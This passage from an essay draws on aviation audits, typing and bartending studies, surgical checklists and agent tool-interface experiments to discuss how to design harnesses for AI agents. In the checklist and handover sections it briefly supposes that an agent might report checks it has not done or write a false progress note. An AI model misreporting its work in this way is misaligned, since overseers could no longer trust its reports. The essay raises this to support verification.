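Good pilots catch many of their own errors, but that can't fully explain why many errors do no harm. Crews didn't notice, or didn't respond to, about 45% of the errors. At least 20% of all errors did no harm even though the crew did nothing about them. That minimum assumes that crews responded to none of the errors that had consequences, and the true share is higher if they responded to some of them.

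Some kinds of error were much more dangerous than others. Mistakes in handling the aircraft, such as setting the wrong speed or flap position, made up a third of the errors but three-quarters of those with consequences. These proportions imply that more than half of handling errors had consequences. Procedural errors, such as missing a checklist item, had consequences only about an eighth of the time.

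Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) compared three airlines earlier, in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*. In their data, "threats" are difficulties from outside the crew, such as bad weather, a faulty instrument or a controller's mistake. The bottom row is the number of errors per flight multiplied by the share of errors that had consequences.

| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
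|---|---|---|---|
| Threats per flight | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors per flight | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Errors with consequences per flight | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Crews at Airline C made almost three times as many errors as crews at Airline A, but about the same number had consequences. Airline C's crews also faced far fewer threats, which may be why their mistakes did so little harm. Helmreich and colleagues saw the large share of harmless errors as a sign that the aviation system is robust. However, they counted errors that the crew caught and corrected as harmless, so this share reflects the pilots' skill as well as the system around them.

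In one example from the Flight Safety Foundation, a first officer entered the wrong waypoint into the flight computer before departure, and a routine cross-check caught it. In another, a captain accidentally pressed the altitude-hold button twice, which turned the function on and then off again. Neither pilot noticed the mistake, but the captain saw from the instruments that the plane had left its assigned altitude, in time to fly it back and turn the function on properly.

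An airline can also change how often its crews get into trouble. Continental Airlines learned from its 1996 audit that it had no clear guidelines on when to abandon a landing. It set up committees to address the problems the audit found, and it trained its pilots in managing errors. By the next audit, in 2000, approaches that broke the airline's criteria had fallen by 70%. The airline changed both training and procedures in that period, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

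These audits suggest a better way to test agents than recording only whether they finished the task, as most tests do. A shop that keeps its agent's full trajectories can also count wrong lookups, rejected payments and repaired records, and find out which kinds of error tend to cause harm. But it can't assume that three-quarters of its agent's errors will be harmless, because a new refund system may have nothing like an airliner's second pilot, its warning systems or the procedures that airlines have refined over decades.

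### How typists catch their slips

Typing resembles an agent's work in that a typist produces a long series of symbols and can see each one on a screen. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 sentences. About 6.3% of their key presses were deletions, and 1.17% of the finished text was wrong. Deletions overstate the number of mistakes, because typists often delete correct letters to get back to a wrong one. Still, most people corrected most of their errors. In *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting*, typists corrected about 13% of their words and left two or three words in a hundred wrong.

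Even experts leave a noticeable number of mistakes when they don't correct their work. Dhakal and colleagues cite older studies in which typists, most of them professionals, had error rates of 1.0% to 3.2% when told not to fix anything.

In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) gave typists very little time to correct their errors. Participants, who typed about 75 words a minute, heard an uncommon word of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type it. In the larger of two experiments, more than a fifth of the attempts contained an error. Participants noticed 68% to 69% of the errors but tried to correct only 29% to 37%. Volunteers in the study by Dhakal and colleagues, who copied sentences at their own pace, did much better. The time limit probably explains much of the difference, although typing an uncommon word from dictation is also harder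 than copying a sentence.

Typists seem to have repaired some errors without knowing it. When participants had used the backspace key on an error, they later reported making no error in 19% of cases in the first experiment and 10% in the second. Pinet and Nozari checked whether participants had forgotten, but the pattern of unreported repairs didn't fit that explanation.

To find out how typists know that they have made a mistake, Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, used a program that secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and added errors to some correctly typed words. According to Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, typists tended to accept blame for the added errors and to miss their own errors when the program had corrected them.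 However, their typing slowed down only after real errors. Part of the system that controls their fingers had detected the mistakes, even though they relied on the screen when reporting errors. In Rieger and Bart's own survey, typists also said that they relied on the screen more than on any other source to detect errors.

These experiments show that skilled people can misjudge their own work when the feedback is wrong. An agent whose payment tool reports success when the payment has failed is in a similar position to a typist whose screen shows something other than what they typed. However, the typists also had evidence from their own movements, and the experiments can't show whether a language model has anything comparable.

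### What surgical checklists changed

The strongest test of whether surroundings matter is to change them and see how the same kind of work changes. Hospitals did this with the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, the patient's identity, the operation and that all the sponges are accounted for.

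*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist for surgical teams at eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. There was no control group, so other changes at the hospitals during the study could explain part of the improvement. Surgical teams may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

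Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied a much larger group, comparing more than 215,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths like the one in the earlier study.

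One explanation, which the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape gave in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), is that staff in Ontario's hospitals probably did not really use the checklist. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but staff can tick a box without stopping to talk. Three months may also be too short for a team to change its habits. Researchers trained and supported the eight hospitals in the earlier study, but Ontario did not provide this help in the same way across the province. Before either group had a checklist, Ontario's death rate was also less than half that of the eight hospitals, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit.

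A trial with a stronger design suggests that checklists can work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to groups of surgical staff at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, but the overall fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance. Together, the three studies make it likely that a checklist reduces complications when teams use it properly, but much less likely that just requiring one does.

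A shop could give its refund agent a similar checklist, with items such as confirming the order, the amount and the card before making a payment. We can't tell from the hospital studies how much this would help, because a list that gets a nurse to speak up to a surgeon may do nothing for a single model. An agent, like a hospital, can also report checks it hasn't done, so the shop would have to compare the completed checklist with the record of the agent's tool calls.

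## How do experts arrange a workplace so that the next step is easy to choose?

Cooks, bartenders and mechanics often arrange the objects in front of them so that they can see what to do next, whereas a surgical team with a checklist reads its next step from a page. A cook who sets out the eggs, mushrooms and bread for one customer's breakfast doesn't have to remember the order while cooking it. The cook still makes every choice, but can make most of them at a glance.

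An AI agent depends on its surroundings even more than a cook does, because a model can use only its training and the text in its context. Developers already have agents write themselves notes and task lists during long jobs. Knowing why an arranged kitchen or bar works, and what happens when someone removes the arrangement, helps developers judge how well these notes and lists are likely to work.

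### Using space to simplify a choice

*The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) describes how people arrange objects to make tasks easier, drawing on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and on experiments with the computer game Tetris. Some arrangements simplify choice by reducing the number of actions a person considers or making the next one obvious. Others simplify perception, as when someone doing a jigsaw puts all the blue pieces in one pile. People also use objects to avoid working something out in their heads. For example, Tetris players spin a falling piece on the screen to see whether it will fit, which takes about 200 milliseconds, compared with 1,000 to 1,800 to imagine the same rotation.

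Kirsh defines a workplace as well designed for a task if, wherever a person has to make a choice, the surroundings provide enough information to make it immediately. Whether a workplace meets this definition depends on the person's skills, since a layout that makes the choice clear to an expert may mean nothing to a beginner.

Kirsh's own kitchen is a simple example. To make a salad, Kirsh gathers the unwashed vegetables beside the sink and sets each one apart after washing it. Once they are all clean, Kirsh carries them to the cutting board, where the knives are. The position of a tomato therefore shows whether it needs to be washed or cut next.

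| Where the tomato is | What its position means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| In the first pile by the sink | Not yet washed | Wash it |
| In the second pile by the sink | Washed, but other vegetables are not | Wash the rest, then carry them all to the board |
| Beside the cutting board | Washed but not cut | Cut it |

A cook who found the same tomato on a bare counter could wash it, cut it, put it in the bowl or eat it, and would have to remember whether it was clean. In the arranged kitchen, the cook needs only the three rules in the table. If a phone call interrupts the work, the cook or anyone else who knows the rules can resume it without having to remember where it stopped.

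The piles are useful because clean and dirty tomatoes can be hard to tell apart. That is also the system's weakness, because if someone drops a dirty tomato in the clean pile, the next cook will follow the rules and serve it. The false tax record in Santos's pilot caused damage in the same way.

For some tasks, we can work out how much searching an arrangement saves. Suppose a mechanic is reassembling an alternator with ten parts, each of which fits in only one place and only when its turn comes. A mechanic who doesn't know the sequence may have to try all ten parts to find the first, nine to find the second, and so on, for a total of up to 55 tries. If the mechanic laid the parts in a line while removing them, putting them back in reverse order takes ten tries.

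Kirsh doubted that such calculations reveal much about real work, since people rarely search through every possibility. Arrangements also have limits. Someone can kick a long line of parts out of order. If a person assembling a desk lays the panels on the floor in the positions where they will join, the layout shows where each panel goes but no longer which to attach first.

Most of these arrangements provide information and leave the person free to do something else. Kirsh distinguishes them from physical constraints, such as a wedge that holds a door shut, by imagining an adviser who can answer any question instantly. The adviser would make the piles of vegetables unnecessary but couldn't hold the door shut. In a shop, a label reading "already refunded" is information, while a payment tool that rejects a second refund is a constraint.

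Apart from the Tetris experiments, Kirsh's evidence comes mostly from watching people work. These observations show that skilled people arrange things constantly, but not how many mistakes they would make if they couldn't.

### Taking the cues away from bartenders

Beach (1993), in *Becoming a Bartender*, studied how students at a commercial school in New York learned to mix about 100 drinks from memory in two weeks. Beach first took the course as a student and noticed two kinds of memory aid. Students used verbal aids, repeating the names of the drinks to themselves and looking up recipes in a guide. The glasses also served as reminders. Bartenders don't serve a martini in a collins glass, so a glass on the bar rules out most drinks, and the colour and amount of liquid in it narrow down what to add next.

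The participants were ten students halfway through the course, ten graduates who had passed their final exams the day before, and two instructors with six and ten years' experience as professional bartenders. For each trial, they heard an order for four drinks and mixed them against the clock. Everyone filled three orders using ordinary glasses, then three using opaque black glasses that all had the same shape. To see what was already in a black glass, a participant had to tip it and look inside.

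| Average per order of four drinks | Students | Graduates | Instructors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, both kinds of glass | 258 s | 156 s | 82 s |
| Wrong drinks, ordinary glasses | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Wrong drinks, black glasses | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Ingredient errors, ordinary glasses | 2.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ingredient errors, black glasses | 2.83 | 1.57 | 0 |

The graduates' averages correspond to about 2 wrong drinks out of 120 with ordinary glasses and 36 out of 120 with black ones. The students did about as well with the black glasses as with the ordinary ones, so awkwardness alone doesn't explain the graduates' extra errors. Everyone used the black glasses second, so practice should have improved the graduates' results with them.

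The students relied on other aids, repeating drink names aloud an average of 2.6 times per order and looking at the recipe guide 2.2 times. When Beach had them count backwards by threes while mixing, which makes it hard to rehearse names, their wrong drinks rose from 0.10 to 0.43 per order. Counting made no significant difference to the graduates, who had almost stopped rehearsing. They also rarely opened the guide, even with the black glasses, although it was always available. They had become faster and more accurate by relying on the glasses, and when the glasses stopped helping, they didn't go back to the slower method.

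The two instructors, who were the only experienced bartenders in the study, mixed no wrong drinks whether or not the glasses were distinctive. Their results therefore don't support the conclusion that more skilled bartenders rely more on distinctive glasses. They always placed glasses for the same type of drink next to each other, with gaps between the types. Beach suggests that they may have linked each drink to a position on the bar instead of a glass shape. If so, they also relied on their surroundings, but they used a cue that they made themselves and that a change of glassware couldn't remove. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the study included only two instructors.

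The paper also prints the same figures for the graduates' errors and for the number of times they looked into the glasses and arranged them by position, so one set is almost certainly a misprint. The error figures are probably correct, because a separate breakdown of the same errors, by whether participants were counting backwards, gives matching averages.

Some experts keep the whole order in their heads. *An observation of skilled memory in waitresses* (Stevens, 1993) describes earlier research on a waiter who could remember up to 20 meal orders without writing them down. The researchers explained his skill with a model they had developed from a runner who learned to recall 84 digits by treating them as running times. Both men used strategies for fitting new items into knowledge they already had, and the runner needed lengthy practice to do it. Arranging the workplace achieves the same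 reliability with less effort, and beginners can benefit from it too.

### Positions that stand for numbers

A short-order cook has several pieces of meat on the grill at once, each customer wants theirs cooked differently, and the outside of a steak is a poor guide to the inside. The cook can keep track of what each customer wants by putting rare orders at one end of the grill and well-done orders at the other, so that the position of each piece shows how done it should be.

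*The Ecological Expert* (Kirlik, 1998) analyses how cooks at different skill levels use their own actions to create this kind of information. The most expert cooks created a model of the cooking's progress on the grill itself, which they could use instead of a mental one. For example, a cook could slide every piece of food one place to the left each minute. Each piece's position would then show how long it had been cooking, so the cook wouldn't need to remember any times.

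When people can't see a process, engineers usually give them a better display. Kirlik recommends also giving them more ways to act, because designers can't always build a complete and accurate display, and people can often produce the missing information themselves. A refund agent, for example, could have a tool for labeling orders. If it found a payment split across two cards, it could label the order "needs staff" and move on, and neither it nor a later agent would have to investigate the order again.

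Airline pilots turn numbers into positions too. An aircraft's minimum safe speed for landing depends on its weight and on how far the crew has extended the wing flaps. While they still have time, the pilots look up the speeds they will need and mark them on the airspeed dial with small movable markers called speed bugs. During the approach, they can compare the needle with the next marker instead of recalling a number. Edwin Hutchins, who studied this practice in the 1990s, argued that the memory for the speeds belongs to the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, the reference cards and the dials.

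But if the crew looks up the wrong weight, every comparison with the markers will be wrong until someone notices. So the best time to check a marker is when a pilot sets it, before anyone relies on it. The same applies to an agent's notes, which may affect hundreds of later steps.

### Two explanations of why simple rules are enough

Kirsh describes work by the AI researchers Hammond, Converse and Grass on how people keep their surroundings stable. People repeatedly return a place to a condition they know how to deal with, so their old plans still work and don't have to cover every contingency. A cook who washes the pan and hangs it up each night can start every morning by taking it off the hook. Otherwise, the cook might have to find and wash the pan before making breakfast.

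Tidying a workplace helps more when a plan depends on more things being in place. If a plan needs ten items and each is in place 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be ready only about 60% of the time. If tidying raises each item to 99.5%, all ten will be ready about 95% of the time. Tidying takes work, so it is worthwhile only if the same plan will be used again.

Philip Agre and Ian Horswill, whose research on kitchens Kirsh cites, put more weight on regularities that are already in the setting. An egg goes from whole to broken to beaten to cooked, and never back. A cook who sees a beaten egg while making an omelette therefore knows which steps are done, and the only sensible next step is to cook it. A bowl stays where someone puts it, and a dirty one can be washed and reused. Kettles whistle, and ovens have lights and timers. In a setting like this, a cook can do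 much of the work by following one rule for each condition.

These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different changes to the refund system. Following Hammond and colleagues, the shop would end each run by closing open records and clearing half-written emails, so that the next run starts from a familiar state. Ordinary code in the harness could do this reliably. Following Agre and Horswill, the shop would redesign the order record so that a refund moves in one direction through "requested", "approved", "paid" and "customer told", with one next action for each status.

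If the status of an order always settles the next step in this second design, the shop doesn't need a language model to choose it, because a short program could do so more cheaply and without errors of judgement. In Kirsh's account, experts act on habit and simple rules most of the time, and start to deliberate only when those fail. This suggests that the shop could leave the routine sequence to code and use the model to read the customer's message, judge whether the photograph shows a cracked kettle, and deal with orders that don't fit the scheme.

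### What coding agents leave for the next session

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works on a program for days has to split the work into sessions. Each session starts with no memory of the last one, so the agent has to rely on what the harness puts in its context and what it finds in its files. It is like a cook who has to take over a half-made dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen every few hours.

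In 2025 Anthropic described how it arranges such work for its coding agents. The agents had tended to attempt the whole program at once and run out of room partway through, so the agent in the next session had to guess what they had been doing. Later in a project, an agent might see that some features worked and conclude that the job was finished. To address these problems, Anthropic had the agent in the first session write a detailed list of the features the program needed, all marked as not yet working. In every later session, the agent reads a progress file and the recent commits, which are saved versions of the code with short descriptions. It then picks one unfinished feature, builds and tests it, and leaves a new commit and a progress note.

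These practices all have counterparts in a kitchen. Like the row of alternator parts, the feature list shows what remains and makes it harder to stop early. Working on one feature at a time keeps the number of possible next actions small. Leaving the code in working order at the end of a session is the stabilising that Hammond and colleagues described. But Anthropic's report describes engineering practice, not an experiment like Beach's, and it doesn't establish how much each file contributes.

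Zhao's arithmetic chains give some indirect support for handing work to a fresh session, but Zhao supplied the halfway value and knew it was right. An agent that writes its own handover notes may get them wrong. The weak effect of scratchpad tools, described in the next section, suggests that giving an agent a place to write is not enough.

### Notes that describe the work and records that are part of it

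Beach's two kinds of memory aid help to explain which handover files an agent should trust. The name of a drink has no physical connection with the drink, so a bartender can keep repeating the wrong name. The red vermouth in a glass is part of the drink. A progress note resembles the spoken name, because an agent can write "refund tool finished" whether or not the tool works. Committed code and test results are closer to the vermouth. A test can be badly written, but its result still depends on what the code does.

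Suppose the shop's agent reconciles the month's 1,000 payments in 20 sessions and ends each session by writing a sentence about how far it got. If each of the 19 handovers has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is only a 68% chance that all of them will be right. A mistake could make the next session skip fifty payments or process them twice. The shop could instead keep a table with one row per payment and have the database mark a row as matched only when the amounts agree. If this cuts the chance of a bad handover to 0.1%, there is a 98% chance that all 19 will be right. The agent can then follow a rule as simple as the one at the sink, which is to take the first payment not yet marked.

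A written note is still the best place for information that a status can't record, such as why the agent gave up on a method in an earlier session, or that a supplier's invoices use the American date format. The agent's notes should mostly contain this kind of information, and the harness can compute the rest.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Beach's instructors had six and ten years of bartending in which to develop their system. A new agent session starts with no experience of the project, even if many sessions have worked on it before. Unless a developer retrains the model, those sessions can help the new one only through what they left in the environment. Much of what makes an expert's workplace effective is therefore useless to an agent, because it depends on the expert remembering what the arrangement means.

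One cook in the videos that Kirsh discusses cut a stick of butter nearly in two and laid the knife on the piece she had measured. The knife marked that piece as special, but only the cook knew why. Similarly, if a coding agent creates a file called "temp2", an agent in the next session has no way to recover the meaning. In experiments by Lansdale that Kirsh cites, even people were bad at recalling where icons were on a screen when the locations were arbitrary, and having a system helped them a great deal. The equivalent for an agent is a descriptive file name, a standard format and a sentence of explanation.

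An agent has an advantage over a new member of staff because it can read long instructions in seconds and is already familiar, from training, with common conventions such as commit histories and to-do lists. The bartending graduates gave up the recipe guide because looking things up was too slow to keep doing while working. Reading is much faster for a model, so text can provide more of the guidance that people get from glasses and their positions. The model's familiarity with common conventions is also a reason for a shop to prefer widely used formats to clever ones of its own.

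People also notice things they weren't looking for. A cook walking past the stove sees that a pan is smoking, but an agent sees only what its harness puts in the context or what it retrieves with a tool. A warning in a file has no effect if the agent never opens the file. If the next step depends on certain information, the harness should put that information in the context at that step.

A shop can test whether its own agent uses such cues by removing them, as Beach did. It could have the agent finish some half-done reconciliation jobs with the status table and the note, with the table alone, and with the table and a note that contains a planted mistake. If the agent does as well without the note, the shop can drop the note. If the agent follows the planted mistake even though the table contradicts it, the shop should stop letting agents record the state of the work in their own words.

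## How much does the form of a tool change what an agent does?

Two tools can give an agent the same abilities but lead it to work differently. For example, one tool might print all 3,000 lines of a file, while another shows 100 numbered lines at a time. Most experiments that compare such designs use agents that fix software, because researchers can check a fix by running the program's tests and can repeat the same task many times.

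### SWE-agent's interface

In 2024, language models could write short programs but rarely managed to fix a bug in a large one. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) suspected that part of the problem was the command line, where an agent types text commands to find, read and change files. Many of these commands have dozens of options, and some print nothing whether or not they worked. The researchers left the model unchanged and built simpler tools on top of the command line.

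The file viewer built by Princeton NLP, a university group, shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the file's length and the number of lines above and below. The search command lists the files that contain a term. If it finds more than 50 results, it prints none of them and suggests a narrower search. The list leaves out the matching code because, according to Princeton NLP, showing more of it confused the model.

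To edit a file, the agent specifies the first and last lines to replace and the new text. Before the edit takes effect, a syntax checker looks for mistakes such as an extra bracket. If it finds a serious one, the tool discards the edit and shows the agent the error, with the code before and after the edit. Otherwise, the viewer displays the changed passage. When a command produces no output, the agent gets a message confirming that the command ran.

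SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. The previous best system, which wrote a fix without exploring the code, had solved 3.8%. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time and tested each version on 300 of the tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
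| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check | 15.0% |
| All old outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No editing tool | 10.3% |
| Plain command line, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain command line, no worked example | 7.3% |

Agents did worse with one of the search tools than with no search tool. It worked like the search box in a code editor, with a command for moving to the next match. A person stops at the first useful result, but the agents tended to go through every match, which used up their budget and filled their context.

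The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points compares SWE-agent with a plain command line that had no worked example. Compared with a command line that had one, the gain is 7 points. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since 3 points is only nine tasks and the set of tasks an agent solved changed considerably from run to run. The results for the editing tool are more convincing, because removing it lowered the solve rate by almost 8 points.

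Agents also got stuck on editing. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the syntax check rejected at least one edit. An agent attempting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually producing a valid one, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. These figures imply that a little over a fifth of edits failed at first. Difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly, so the drop doesn't prove that failing made the agents worse. But a failed edit also stays in the context, where it can encourage more errors, as happened in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

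### Back to the command line

Newer models can fix the same kind of bug without special tools. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. The 500 tasks are a subset of SWE-bench that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests, so the score isn't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 12.5%, but most of the improvement clearly came from the models. SWE-bench's maintainers use the same minimal harness to compare models rather than tools.

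The form of a tool may still matter. Several models score above 95% on the benchmark, which leaves little room to show that one interface is better than another, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on it. The benchmark's average scores also don't measure consistency.

Tools designed for older models can become a poor fit for newer ones. The software company GitHub has an AI reviewer that checks proposed code changes for problems. Its search and reading tools, partly inspired by SWE-agent, returned extra code around what the agent asked for, because earlier models often failed to fetch the context they needed. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems when the company replaced these tools with three plainer ones from another of its products.

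The new tools came with instructions written for a general coding assistant, and the review agent was exploring the whole project. GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the agent would start from the changed lines, search for specific evidence and only then open files. Reviews then cost about 20% less than with the old setup, with no important loss of quality, although GitHub did not publish the quality scores. Similar instructions did not bring the same gain in the general assistant, whose tasks often involve exploring. GitHub's account suggests that a test of a tool also tests the instructions that come with it.

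### Six interfaces with the same abilities

A new tool often gives an agent both new information and a new way to get it, so it's hard to know which helped. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Devil Is in the Interface* by building six interfaces that let an agent do almost exactly the same things.

The first interface was the command line alone. The second added simple tools for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file. The third added a search tool that accepts a request in ordinary English and passes it to a second copy of the same model, which runs the usual search commands. In the fourth, the agent wrote short Python programs instead of calling tools. The other two combined the command line with a place to write, either a list of hypotheses about the bug or a free-form scratchpad.

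The researchers tested three models on 65 bugs from 25 software projects. Each model attempted each bug ten times through each interface, for a total of 11,700 trajectories. Each model's average success rate was about the same across interfaces, but its consistency varied. The table shows consistency as pass^9, the chance that nine attempts at the same bug all succeed.

| Interface | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
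|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| Simple tools | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Search in English | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| Python | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.252 |
| Hypothesis list | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Scratchpad | 0.017 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Only the simple tools improved consistency for all three models, and they helped the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, by far the most. With ten attempts per bug, a bug adds 1 to the pass^9 total if all ten succeed, 0.1 if nine succeed, and nothing otherwise. Over the 65 bugs, Qwen's total rose from about 1.3 to about 6.1, while Kimi's rose by only about 1 and Claude's by about 2.

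Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen and Kimi with 30 attempts per bug and got similar results, so luck in individual attempts probably doesn't explain the gains. On three other sets of coding tasks, the simple tools raised pass^5 by 8 to 16 percentage points for Qwen and by 0 to 4 points for Kimi.

### Fewer ways to write a bad command

To change one line of a file from the command line, an agent might use a utility called sed. The agent has to put the text to find, the replacement and the file name into one command, with a backslash before any character that sed would otherwise treat as an instruction. If the text isn't in the file, sed normally changes nothing and reports no error, so the agent may carry on as if the edit had worked. A simple text-replacement tool takes the file name, old text and new text as separate inputs, and it can report that the old text wasn't there.

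With only the command line, Qwen averaged 3.1 errors per attempt, while Kimi and Claude averaged about half an error or less. With the simple tools, Qwen's broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors in which it tried to use a wrong or nonexistent file or other target rose from 0.52 to 0.97, possibly because the stricter tools reported mistakes that had gone unreported on the command line. Fewer errors would explain why Qwen became more consistent, and the stronger models would have had less to gain because they made few errors to begin with, but Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

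A better form can't make the agent choose the right action. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, described the same tools either in prose or in a schema, a strict machine-readable list of the inputs each tool accepts. The schema reduced malformed calls but not valid calls that were unhelpful. This is weak evidence, because the only model tested was tiny and solved none of the tasks in any condition. But the distinction also applies to the refund agent, since a form can ensure that it supplies an order number but not that it has picked the right order.

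However, the simple tools made Kimi and Claude read about 20% more text in total, because these models often combined several operations in one command and now had to do them one at a time. Qwen rarely combined operations and made fewer errors with the simple tools, so it read about a third less.

### Shorter runs, wider searches and unused notes

When agents wrote Python instead of using the command line, their average number of steps fell from 77 to 46 for Qwen, 65 to 47 for Kimi and 80 to 55 for Claude. One Python program could find a file, change it and run a check, which usually took the command-line agent several steps.

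Fewer steps save more text than one might expect, because the harness sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each step adds about the same amount, the model reads, besides its instructions, a total of roughly

H × (T − 1) / 2

tokens, where H is the length of the finished history and T is the number of steps. Qwen's history was about 30,800 tokens long with the command line and 28,800 with Python, which is almost the same. But the formula gives about 1.17 million tokens read over 77 steps and 0.65 million over 46, a saving of 44%. Xu and colleagues report an even larger saving of 56.3% in their headline result.

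The agents were less reliable with Python. Pass^5 and pass^7 fell for all three models, and Qwen's pass^9 fell almost to zero. A developer using a weak model may therefore have to choose between the lower cost of Python and the more consistent results of simple tools.

Searching in English led agents to read a wider range of files. The researchers counted a file as relevant if agents had read it in several successful attempts with every interface. Agents searching in English found 5 to 6 percentage points more of the relevant files, but more of what they read was irrelevant. Their searches varied more from one attempt to the next than command-line searches did, but their fixes were hardly more varied.

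The two note-taking tools changed little about what the agents did. The agents' scratchpad notes were mostly close to the reasoning they produced without the scratchpad, and they rarely used the hypothesis list to compare explanations. Both tools gave a model a second place to write what was already in its context. The experiment didn't test handover notes between sessions, so it doesn't show that those are useless.

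### Error messages that list the alternatives

Even with a well-designed tool, some of an agent's calls will fail, and its next step then depends on what the tool returns. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with two fairly small models playing 50 text adventure games. The models could make at most four calls per game. When ordinary code rejected a move, it returned either a raw error or a message that gave the location of the mistake, the value the model had supplied and the allowed values.

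The full message raised success by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other. Nearly all the gain came from the list of permitted values, since a message with only the location and the mistaken value did little better than the raw error. Whether the full message was in prose or a structured format made almost no difference.

This is the strongest controlled evidence on the wording of error messages, but the benefit is probably smaller in real work. In a game, a list of legal moves brings the player much closer to the answer. A payment service can list the accepted currencies, but it can't determine which of a customer's orders arrived broken.

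A failed call can do harm just by staying in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six small models it studied became more likely to write a call again after seeing it fail. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, although none of them would have chosen that call before the failure. The paper attributes most of this effect to the call being in the text, whatever the error message says. On one set of tasks, the message made the problem slightly worse, perhaps because explaining the error meant naming the tool and the bad input again.

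A harness could delete failed calls, but this doesn't suit every model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave 13 open models the same error, varying where it appeared and how much of the history was included. A short note with guidance helped in many cases. For some Llama models, keeping the failed exchange and adding a new user message prevented a serious problem in which the agent simply stopped. No arrangement was best for every model. When a model produced a valid reply after badly formatted ones, SWE-agent compromised by deleting all the old error messages except the first.

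### How many tools to show

Each tool takes up space in the context because the model has to read its name, description and list of inputs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads its first request.

Larger collections of tools also make it harder for a model to choose the right one. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that could see the whole collection picked the right tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% of the time with 640. GitHub cut the standard tools in its coding assistant from about 40 to 13 and put the rest into groups that the model could open when needed. Success on coding benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the full set, the agent had tended to ignore instructions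 and call tools it didn't need.

The usual solution for very large collections of tools is to search for a few suitable ones and show the model only those. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes one version, in which the model first sees only names and short descriptions and loads a tool's full definition before using it.

A shortlist can also be too short. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists that were usually short but grew when necessary, and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. But in a collection of 3,251 tools, the adjustable lists contained the right tool slightly less often (61.9% against 64.7%).

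A shop whose refund agent has about 15 tools doesn't need a search system. It would probably gain more by removing tools that overlap, such as two that both change an order's status.

Tool names seem to matter too, but the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends grouping related tools under a shared word, as in "asana_search" and "asana_projects_search". Whether the shared word came first or last made a noticeable difference in the company's tests, but the effect varied between models. Anthropic gives no figures and advises developers to test names on their own tasks.

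### Formats for editing a file

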